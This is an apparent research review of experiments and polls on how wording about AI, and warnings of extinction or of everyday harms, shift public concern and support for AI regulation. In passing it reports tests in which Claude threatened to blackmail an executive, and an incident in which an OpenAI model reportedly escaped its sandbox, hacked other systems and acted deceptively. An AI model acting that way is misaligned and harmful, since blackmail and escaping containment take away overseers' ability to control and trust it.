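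Most participants read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. The excerpts were about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which companies such as Netflix and Amazon use to suggest films and products). The researchers had edited each set into an agent version and a tool version with the same content. The tool version replaced verbs associated with people, so "the model thinks about the problem" could become "the model processes the problem". It also changed who was acting, so "the model performs a task" could become "the model is used to perform a task". In one passage, readers of the agent version read that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while readers of the tool version read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

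Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and the researchers compared how much their answers changed under each version. They measured 13 outcomes and used Bayes factors to judge whether the wording had an effect. A Bayes factor of 7 in favour of no effect means the results were seven times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it had an effect of the size the researchers considered plausible. The researchers treated a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong. The table gives the results for both technologies combined.

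| Outcome | Bayes factor in favour of no effect |
|---|---|
| AI will replace human work (six questions combined) | 9.2 |
| AI's overall effect on society | 8.2 |
| How well safety testing works | 8.0 |
| Responsibility of the AI system for harm | 7.3 |
| Humans losing control of AI | 7.1 |
| Responsibility of the user for harm | 6.7 |
| Responsibility of the developer or deployer for harm | 6.4 |
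| AI will match human teachers within 10 to 20 years | 1.8 |

The evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the question about teachers. The two versions changed answers to questions about loss of control by almost the same amount, with an average difference of 0.03 points on a five-point scale. This result is especially informative because a machine that "thinks" and "decides" sounds harder to control than one that people use.

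A small effect is still possible. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect, and Hou and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming any effect would be about half as large as they had first assumed. The evidence for no effect then reached the moderate level on only two of the 13 outcomes for language models, down from seven, and on three for recommendation systems, down from ten. So the experiment is good evidence against a large immediate effect, but not against a slight one that might build up as people hear the same wording for years.

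These results resemble those for "killer robots" more than those for influenza, where describing the virus as the actor raised concern. Familiarity with chatbots could be one reason. Almost 89% of the participants had used one, so many probably already had a view of whether chatbots think. The content may also have mattered more than the verbs. Readers of both versions learned that experts don't fully understand how large language models work, which is unsettling in either wording.

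### A more frightening set of articles

To check that reading could change answers at all, Hou and colleagues gave another group three articles about the dangers of AI. One covered catastrophic risks, another reported the warnings AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave after leaving Google, and the third described tests in which the AI model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. The analysis compared 97 readers' answers before and after reading, without a control group.

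These readers' view of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. The other four groups, which serve as a rough substitute for a control group, became slightly more favourable on both subjects, so answering the questions twice doesn't explain the declines among readers of the warnings.

The result for loss of control was inconclusive. Agreement that humans might lose control fell by 0.14 points after people read the warnings, but the questions had also changed. Before reading, participants were asked about fairly mild statements, such as that people may rely on AI too much. Afterwards, they were asked about more extreme ones, such as that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell further in the other groups, by 0.29 to 0.75 points, so the warnings may have increased concern and partly offset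 the effect of the new questions. However, Hou and colleagues did not test that comparison, and the other groups had read about different subjects.

The loss of confidence in testing could matter for policy. Research on fear appeals suggests that a warning works better when people believe the remedy works. If a warning about AI persuades people that safety tests don't work, some may demand stricter tests, while others may see little point in requiring any. The experiment can't show which response is more common, because the researchers didn't ask about regulation.

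Fear may also lead people to use agent wording. After reading the warnings, people used more humanlike language to describe a chatbot conversation. Hou and colleagues call this evidence strong, but their Bayes factor of 2.671 is below their own threshold for even moderate evidence.

### Does humanlike wording make people trust an AI product?

Drivers trusted a simulated self-driving car more when it had a name and a human voice. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whether a humanlike description has the same effect. They showed 954 people eight pairs of invented products, such as two legal advisers or two tutoring apps. In each pair, one description used humanlike language and the other did not, with the wording assigned at random. Participants chose which product they would trust more for their own use, which would give its users better results,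 or both.

People chose the humanlike description in 51.0% of nearly 5,000 choices about their own use, which was not significantly different from half. The result for other users was almost identical. Humanlike language is therefore unlikely to have a large general effect on trust, whether it concerns thinking, acting, communicating or having a biological brain.

Some products were exceptions. Across the two studies combined, people were more likely to trust recommendation systems and personal assistants for their own use if the description was humanlike. In a pair of legal advisers, people preferred the plain description of Judy but the humanlike description of JurisDecide. But the researchers made so many comparisons that some differences this size would appear by chance, and only one of the eight pairs produced a significant result in the second study.

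Participants also had to choose one product, even if they distrusted both. Some said they picked the less bad option, usually the product that could do less damage if it failed. The experiment therefore shows which description people preferred, but not whether humanlike language changes how much they trust AI in general.

Unlike the drivers in the simulator, readers of a product description had no evidence that the product worked, only a claim, such as that the app "understands" them.

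### Who gets the credit for a painting?

Agent wording had a clearer effect on how people assigned responsibility in a study of AI art. In 2018, the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait produced with an AI algorithm, for $432,500. The publicity stressed the algorithm's role, although an art collective had selected, printed and sold the picture, and other people had written the code.

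In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) had about 320 people recruited online read about a similar case. Half read about a human artist who used AI as a tool, and the other half about an AI artist that acted for itself. In some versions the picture sold at a prestigious auction, and in others it violated copyright and led to a fine. Participants then judged how responsible each party was.

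Compared with the tool description, the agent description made people assign more responsibility to the AI (d of about 0.29, based on the reported test statistic) and less to the artist (about 0.38). They also assigned more to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm (about 0.35). When participants divided up the money or the fine, the agent description lowered the artist's share and raised the technologist's. The pattern was similar whether the outcome was good or bad.

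Critics of humanlike language worry that it lets the people behind a machine escape responsibility. In this experiment it did so for the person using the AI, but not for the person who built it. That makes sense if readers see the AI as the artist and the person who built it as the artist's creator.

Hou and colleagues found moderate evidence that wording did not affect how people assigned responsibility. Epstein and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, but their experiment changed more than the wording. In the agent version, the AI took independent actions, while in the tool version a human directed it. Readers who learn that the artist did less have a good reason to give the artist less credit. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of humanlike language from the effect of what the AI reportedly did.

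Another difference is that Epstein and colleagues asked about the system they had just described, whereas Hou and colleagues asked about new situations, such as a restaurant chatbot that gives a customer the wrong opening hours. A description may therefore influence how people judge one incident without changing their view of AI in general.

None of these three wording experiments measured support for regulation. In the obesity experiment, responsibility and policy support rose together. People who hold a technologist more responsible might likewise support stricter rules for developers, but no one has shown this for AI. If they do, describing actions a system took without human direction would probably affect that support more than changing the verbs.

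## Which warnings about AI move people more, extinction or everyday harm?

Supporters of AI safety policy disagree about whether to warn the public of extinction or of everyday harms such as lost jobs. Most warnings in the AI experiments described so far were about everyday harms, and the few that mentioned catastrophe weren't tested against a warning about everyday harm.

The answer depends on what researchers ask people after showing them the warnings. Warnings of catastrophe make people think AI is more dangerous, and in one experiment they raised support for regulation and for a pause. But when researchers look for the message most likely to make people act, messages about jobs, children and the environment do better than messages about extinction.

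### Do warnings of extinction distract people from other harms?

Some critics argue that warnings about a speculative disaster distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 British people in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

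One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how significant their impact would be.

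The table shows how the ratings of people who read the extinction headlines differed from the control group's. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Dashes mean the article gives no result.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
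| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the standard deviation was about 1.2 points, a reasonable guess for a five-point scale, the effect was a little over d = 0.2. When the researchers asked the same question on a ten-point scale in June, the effect was weaker and was not statistically significant after the correction.

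The headlines had no consistent effect on how people rated present harms. The 0.42-point drop in May is the best evidence for distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. But it did not recur in June, when the measurement was better because each person rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The June p-value implies that a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

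"Does not distract" means only that people who have just read five headlines about extinction don't consistently rate present harms as less likely or less serious. Participants could rate every harm as serious because the scales didn't force them to choose. Attention is scarcer over months, since newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have time for only so many bills. Testing for that kind of distraction would require tracking news coverage, budgets and laws as well as opinions.

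Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms often have institutions in mind. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version of their argument, in which such talk increases hype and investment, which then cause the distraction. The paper objects that ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the worry about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes likewise says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

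People considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally, although extinction would be worse than biased decisions or misinformation. Perhaps they gave both high scores, or didn't take the premise of extinction seriously enough to rate it separately.

These are all beliefs about what AI might do. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI policies in the May experiment, but the main text of their article covers only the ratings of harms and benefits.

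### Fear, hope and support for a pause

In a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger ran an experiment to test whether a warning of catastrophe raises support for controls. The studies of nuclear war and climate change did not include this kind of experiment. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum summarises the results.

Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misused it or it got out of control. The fear version covered only the risks. The hope version highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

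The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. For example, 9% of people who read the fear article rated the risk of an existential catastrophe as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

Roniger then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support. The hope article raised it most, but the differences between the articles could be due to chance. With about 300 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.23 between two articles, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The safer conclusion is that reading about an AI catastrophe raised support for regulation, whatever the article's tone.

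People who thought regulation would be effective supported it more, and Roniger suggests that this helps explain the hope article's result. That would fit the fear-appeal research, in which warnings had more effect when they came with a remedy that seemed to work. However, Roniger randomly assigned the articles, not people's beliefs about regulation, so people who already liked regulation may have been more willing to say that it works.

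By contrast, the fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less supportive. A plausible reason is that the hope article described progress in making AI safe, which is a reason to let that work continue under supervision. Someone who has read only about the danger has less reason to think that anything short of stopping would help. The fear article had this effect even though the question summarised different opinions about a pause.

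Roniger wrote only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles may have contributed. Roniger also acknowledges having tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Most importantly, none of the articles covered everyday harm. The experiment shows that a warning of catastrophe can raise support for controls, but not that it does so more than a warning about jobs or schools.

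### Jobs and children against extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) directly compared warnings about extinction with warnings about everyday harms. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, one for Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations. They write as advocates who want the public to demand AI regulation, and ran the test to find out which messages would help.

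Researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested the messages on 1,063 Americans using a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, and for each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

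Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Those about weapons of mass destruction had moderate scores. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest of all. The paper's abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the results section it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

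MaxDiff produces a ranking, so one theme has to come last even if every message would make people more willing to act. The test had no control group and did not measure willingness to act before and after reading, so it can't show that the existential messages failed to move people or that the messages about jobs succeeded.

People may also have chosen a message because they cared about its subject, whatever they thought of AI. In a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of five countries, people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Someone who already worries about unemployment may find a message about AI and jobs compelling without becoming more concerned about AI.

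Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction might fail to engage people: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and pay less attention to dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The ranking doesn't test these explanations, but it counts somewhat against the first, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also remind people of death, did better than messages about existential risk. An AI takeover may fail to engage people because it seems remote or unfamiliar rather than because it is deadly.

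Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaign could write on a theme. One message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", greatly lowered the mental health average. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning people picked its other messages as best and worst almost equally often.

### A British test of willingness to act

Extinction also came last in a later randomized test. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder, reports the main results. On an index, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

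The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers scaled the index to the best performer. The scores therefore don't mean that the environmental warning moved seven times as many people, and the post doesn't give the underlying effects. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, but the post doesn't break down the signatures by the harm people had read about.

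Social Change Lab also has a practical aim. In an earlier funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, it promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. That aim doesn't obviously favour one harm over another, since a misleading ranking wouldn't help campaigners.

The British and American tests produced similar results on extinction but differed more on jobs, which came first in the American test and well behind the environment in the British one. The American test didn't include the environment as a theme, which may explain part of the difference. Focus groups by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest another reason. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

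In the British test, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This could help explain the environmental result, because when a data centre uses a town's water, people can be angry with its owner and oppose a planning decision. But the researchers didn't randomly assign anger, and people who are ready to act may also be quicker to get angry.

The post supports its case with a real-world comparison. About 300 people joined the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one proposed data centre in Pennsylvania collected over 1,800 signatures. This is weak evidence because attending a protest takes far more effort than signing a petition. The post also mentions that the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade over a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures, so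 the argument may work on legislators even if it fails to mobilise the public.

### Is willingness to act the same as support for a policy?

These rankings don't contradict Roniger's experiment, because an article about catastrophe can raise support for regulation even if an article about children would get more people to sign a petition. Many people may favour mandatory AI testing without doing anything to bring it about, as with the nuclear freeze.

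People who act on everyday harms may demand things that do not address catastrophic risk. A worker angry about losing a job to AI may demand retraining or a tax on robots, and a resident fighting a data centre may be satisfied if the company builds it elsewhere. Neither demand would require a developer to test a dangerous model. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that campaigns on everyday harms can create rules on testing, incident reporting and oversight that also help against catastrophe, but describes this overlap as its least proven claim.

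Focus groups held by the research firm Engagious offer some support for that claim. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI. In the first round, participants supported six safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies tested across the two rounds included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. If most people respond this way, a campaign could win support for such rules without persuading anyone that AI might cause extinction.

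However, the summary gives no figures, not even the number of participants, and focus groups are too small and too carefully chosen to represent the public. People in a group also influence each other's answers. The policies came at the end of a script that argued for them, and the study had no control group, so the results can't show how much of the support existed beforehand.

### Is extinction too implausible or too abstract?

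Engagious also found a possible reason why people resist warnings of catastrophe. The first script cited warnings from the AI company leaders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script instead described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and acted deceptively. Few participants had heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they then stopped seeing catastrophic risks as implausible fearmongering.

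The second round's script also differed in other ways. It acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. Engagious recommends starting with present problems, then describing the incident, then turning to catastrophe, but it didn't compare this order with any other. The incident may explain the difference in results between the rounds, but only a randomized test could confirm that.

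If real incidents do make catastrophe more believable, a ranking of warnings could soon go out of date. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test before this incident, but after widely reported stories about teenagers who died by suicide after talking with chatbots. Focus group participants repeatedly mentioned two of these cases. So in October 2025, people could picture real examples of harm to children but knew of AI takeovers only from films.

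Another experiment suggests that warnings about AI move people more when they can picture the victim. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. Concern rose after every story, but it rose more when the story described identifiable victims than when it gave statistics. Readers rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and that vividness statistically accounted for the difference in concern.

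A warning that everyone will die is close to a statistic, so a story about particular people in a catastrophe might do better than the messages tested so far. But the worst-performing mental health message in the American ranking was a very short personal story, and Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that a message's theme mattered more than its presentation. Stories may be better at raising concern than at making people want to act.

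Longer arguments might also make extinction seem more plausible. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Nate Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

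People's average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The paper's headline figure, a rise in the median from 50% to 70%, makes the change look larger because people chose from broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

People who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people in that group, 9 raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. All the groups started with similar estimates, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the difference. The result fits the idea that a message has less effect on people who have already heard it, although these two groups were very small.

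This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment because there was no control group. The survey can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of answering the same questions twice or wanting to please the speaker. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and 93% agreed beforehand that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Soares was an author of the study and leads an organisation that campaigns on the issue. The event doesn't show how a typical member of the public would respond, or whether a talk about everyday harms would have had a larger effect.

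### Calling extinction a priority

The Harvard survey took its question about a global priority from a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety that preventing extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of American voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 poll.

Agreement with that sentence doesn't show how high AI ranks among people's concerns, because they can call any number of things a priority. For *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), Blue Rose Research had Americans choose between issues facing the country, using the MaxDiff method. In March 2026, AI ranked 30th of 40, although it was gaining importance faster than any other issue the firm tracked.

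A politician with limited time is likely to care more about the ranking than about the 70%. Everyday warnings may have an advantage here because they connect AI to jobs, children or energy bills, which voters may already care about. But none of the experiments described here shows that either kind of warning makes people rank AI higher among their priorities. A message about jobs could just as easily make jobs seem more important without changing AI's ranking.

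### From an argument to a signature

Battiston and colleagues measured several steps between reading a warning about everyday harm and acting on it. The table compares people who read a fictional politician's warning about lost jobs with a control group.

| Step | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|
| Mentioning job losses as an argument about government intervention | +12.1 percentage points |
| Wanting politicians to intervene | +6.7 percentage points |
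| Being willing to sign a petition about automation and AI | No significant change |

The warning gave people an argument and, to a lesser extent, made them want the government to act, but it didn't make them more willing to sign a petition. In the control group, 45% already said they would sign one of three petitions.

The paper's title says that politicizing AI "reduces mobilization potential", but only the optimistic and balanced statements had this effect. The optimistic statement lowered willingness to sign by 3 points, and the balanced statement, which combined the warning with the promised benefits, lowered it by 3.5 points. Hearing both sides may make people less sure what to ask for, so an everyday warning could mobilise fewer people once a company replies. The warning might still affect what people want from government, since the balanced statement raised the share who wanted intervention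 by 4 points.

Battiston and colleagues couldn't match actual signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read. About 3% of participants signed, compared with more than a quarter in the British test. But the petition link had to come at the end of the survey, and signing meant going to another website and supporting the petition publicly. The gap may reflect how easy it was to sign as much as how convinced people were, so signature rates from separate studies are a poor guide to which warning works better.

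The statements mainly affected people who had started with the opposite view. The warning made optimists more likely to mention job losses, while the optimistic statement reduced pessimists' demand for intervention. In the early nanotechnology experiment, by contrast, balanced information made people with different values disagree more. A ceiling effect may partly explain the difference, since pessimists were already thinking about lost jobs.

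A couple of months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again. They found no remaining differences between the groups, either in the general wish for intervention or in support for any particular policy. If people from each group were equally likely to return, this follow-up had about an 80% chance of detecting the original 6.7-point effect in a direct comparison with the control group, but only about a 30% chance of detecting an effect half as large. The warning's effect had therefore probably shrunk, but it may not have disappeared. The American presidential election and the collapse of Germany's government also happened between the two surveys.

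The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, by Roniger, and by Trippenbach and colleagues each measured people's responses only once. The only delayed result among these AI experiments is for a warning about jobs, so it is not known whether the effect of an extinction warning would last longer.

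## How much room do frames have to change opinion on AI policy now?

Nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast, and a similar share think the government has done too little to regulate it. More than eight in ten favour an off switch for the most powerful systems, though that is an easy proposal to agree with. Messages that argue for AI safety policy therefore have fewer people to persuade than the early messages about nanotechnology did. But support can fall sharply when a question offers a milder alternative or mentions a cost.

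### What people think now

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

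Support for more regulation was already high in early 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports on a survey of 1,330 adult citizens that February and March. In the survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said it had done too much. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% said the government had done too little.

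General opinion of AI is harder to summarise because results depend on the answers a survey offers. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys from 2026 that recruited people at random. The table shows three of them, by Pew Research Center, Quinnipiac University and Ipsos.

| Survey | Choice offered | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
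| Pew, June | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Ipsos, October | Bad or good for society | 57% | 42% |

The negative share is similar in all three, while the positive share ranges from 9% to 42%. In Pew's survey, 37% chose the middle answer, and many of them would presumably have called AI good for society if they'd had to choose. The positive share therefore depends heavily on the question. The negative share varies too, though less. In the Annenberg survey, which also offered a middle answer, 42% expected AI's effect on the country to be negative.

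Two polls from early 2023 differed in the same way. Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 48% did. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and Rethink Priorities suggests that this description may have frightened people. The answer options are a likelier cause, since experiments have found that describing AI as an agent makes little difference. Monmouth offered fewer options, and 46% of its respondents expected equal good and harm, compared with 19% in the other poll.

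Questions about extinction also produce very different numbers. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and Roser concludes that most Americans believe the risk exists. But a month later, 33% saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. The two results on extinction are compatible, because people can be concerned about a disaster they consider unlikely.

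Americans have become more negative about AI over the past five years, though not steadily. In Pew's 2021 survey, about twice as many people were more concerned than excited about AI as were more excited than concerned. By 2026, more than five times as many were. On a different question, Semafor reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, after attitudes had improved for two years.

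Opinion on the pace of development seems to have changed little during 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who say so at 63% in February, almost the same as the 64% in September. Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16% did.

### How much does the wording of a policy question matter?

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulating AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways. The table shows results the institute published in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

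| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
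| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

Oversight won every time, but the questions differed in policy as well as wording, so the 19-point range between the highest and lowest figures isn't a framing effect in the usual sense. Someone can consistently want safety testing without wanting a national-security agency to do it. The range is a better guide to how much a pollster can raise or lower the headline figure by choosing what to ask.

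The highest figure also came from a question that contained a warning, because it described the mandatory standards as preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons or from evading human control. The alternative was to make users responsible for any illegal activity, which is not the strongest case against regulation. An opponent would probably have mentioned slower medical research or the cost to small companies.

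Support was highest on three other questions in the survey, which asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. On these, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that Congress should make sure somebody addresses the risk of losing control, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which raises such figures. The statements also mentioned no cost or competing policy. Few people would object to an off switch in principle, and the question didn't specify how it would work or who could use it.

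Support for a temporary ban depended heavily on the alternative. The ban would prevent companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. When the only other choice was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% did when the other choice was mandatory standards. Yet 82% in the same survey had agreed with the similar idea of not building smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it. Campaigners for a pause and companies opposing one could therefore both cite the survey.

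Opinion on local data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind AI, followed the same pattern. Support for banning them fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centers without AI rules to data centers with safeguards, including retraining for workers. Many people seem to support a ban only because they dislike the alternative more.

The institute recruited people from online panels that anyone can join, a method Roser avoided because it can give badly misleading results. Its finding on age looks odd. Concern about AI rose from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over, whereas Ortutay and Sanders report more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The institute surveyed likely voters, which may explain some of the difference. Comparisons between the survey's questions are probably more reliable than its exact percentages.

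### What happens when a question names a cost?

A common argument against strict AI rules is that they would let China overtake the United States. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. The polling firm Change Research, which ran the survey, found something similar in March 2025, when most voters also wanted to keep America's lead. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage its risks and 2 in 10 favoured advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

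These results suggest that the argument about China doesn't easily reverse support for regulation. But losing a lead to China is a distant harm for most people, and fewer than half consider competing with China highly important. The Fox News question also contrasted "careful" development, which is easy to endorse, with "rapid" development, and didn't mention a law.

A cost on people's own bills had much more effect in a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Support for a new data center nearby was 37%, but it fell to 23% if the center would add $5 to monthly energy bills and to 12% if it would add $50. Here the cost came from building the technology rather than regulating it. None of these polls asked whether people would pay $5 a month more for an AI service that had passed a safety test, so it isn't known whether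 support for testing would fall as steeply.

### Choosing between whole packages

Conjoint experiments can also reveal trade-offs. Researchers randomly vary several features of a proposal at once and ask people to choose between two versions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, relied on government or technology companies, and operated at the national or international level. Before choosing, people read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing or warfare.

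People chose proposals aimed at safety more often than those aimed at innovation, by 12 percentage points, or about 56% to 44%. That is a much narrower margin than in the Fox News poll, where 8 in 10 favoured caution. Part of the difference arises because both proposals in some pairs had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. If that happened in half of the pairs, people chose the safety proposal in about 62% of the others. They therefore preferred safety, but not overwhelmingly. This preference was about four times as large as the preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules.

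The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in India and not statistically significant in China. Yet people in China were among those who agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation. People can want rules that promote innovation, so support for "regulation" in a poll doesn't establish support for AI safety policy. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and people in China preferred national to international rules. A message that suits British opinion may therefore be less persuasive in Brazil or China, especially if it calls for government control or a treaty.

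People in countries where AI use is common aren't necessarily less worried about it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". In a separate survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to cause job losses than growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

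### Why small effects may not mean weak arguments

The ceiling effect limits how much a supportive message can add to a large majority. The table applies the bell-curve conversion to three of the American figures above. The two effect sizes used are 0.12, the effect of the 2024 article about AI's risks on support for regulation, and 0.41, the average effect on attitudes in Amsalem and Zoizner's pooled experiments.

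| Opinion | Now | After a message in favour (d = 0.12) | After a message against (d = 0.12) | After a message in favour (d = 0.41) | After a message against (d = 0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer a temporary ban to mandatory standards | 21% | 25% | 18% | 35% | 11% |
| Government has done too little | 65% | 69% | 60% | 79% | 49% |
| Want a guaranteed off switch | 86% | 88% | 83% | 93% | 75% |

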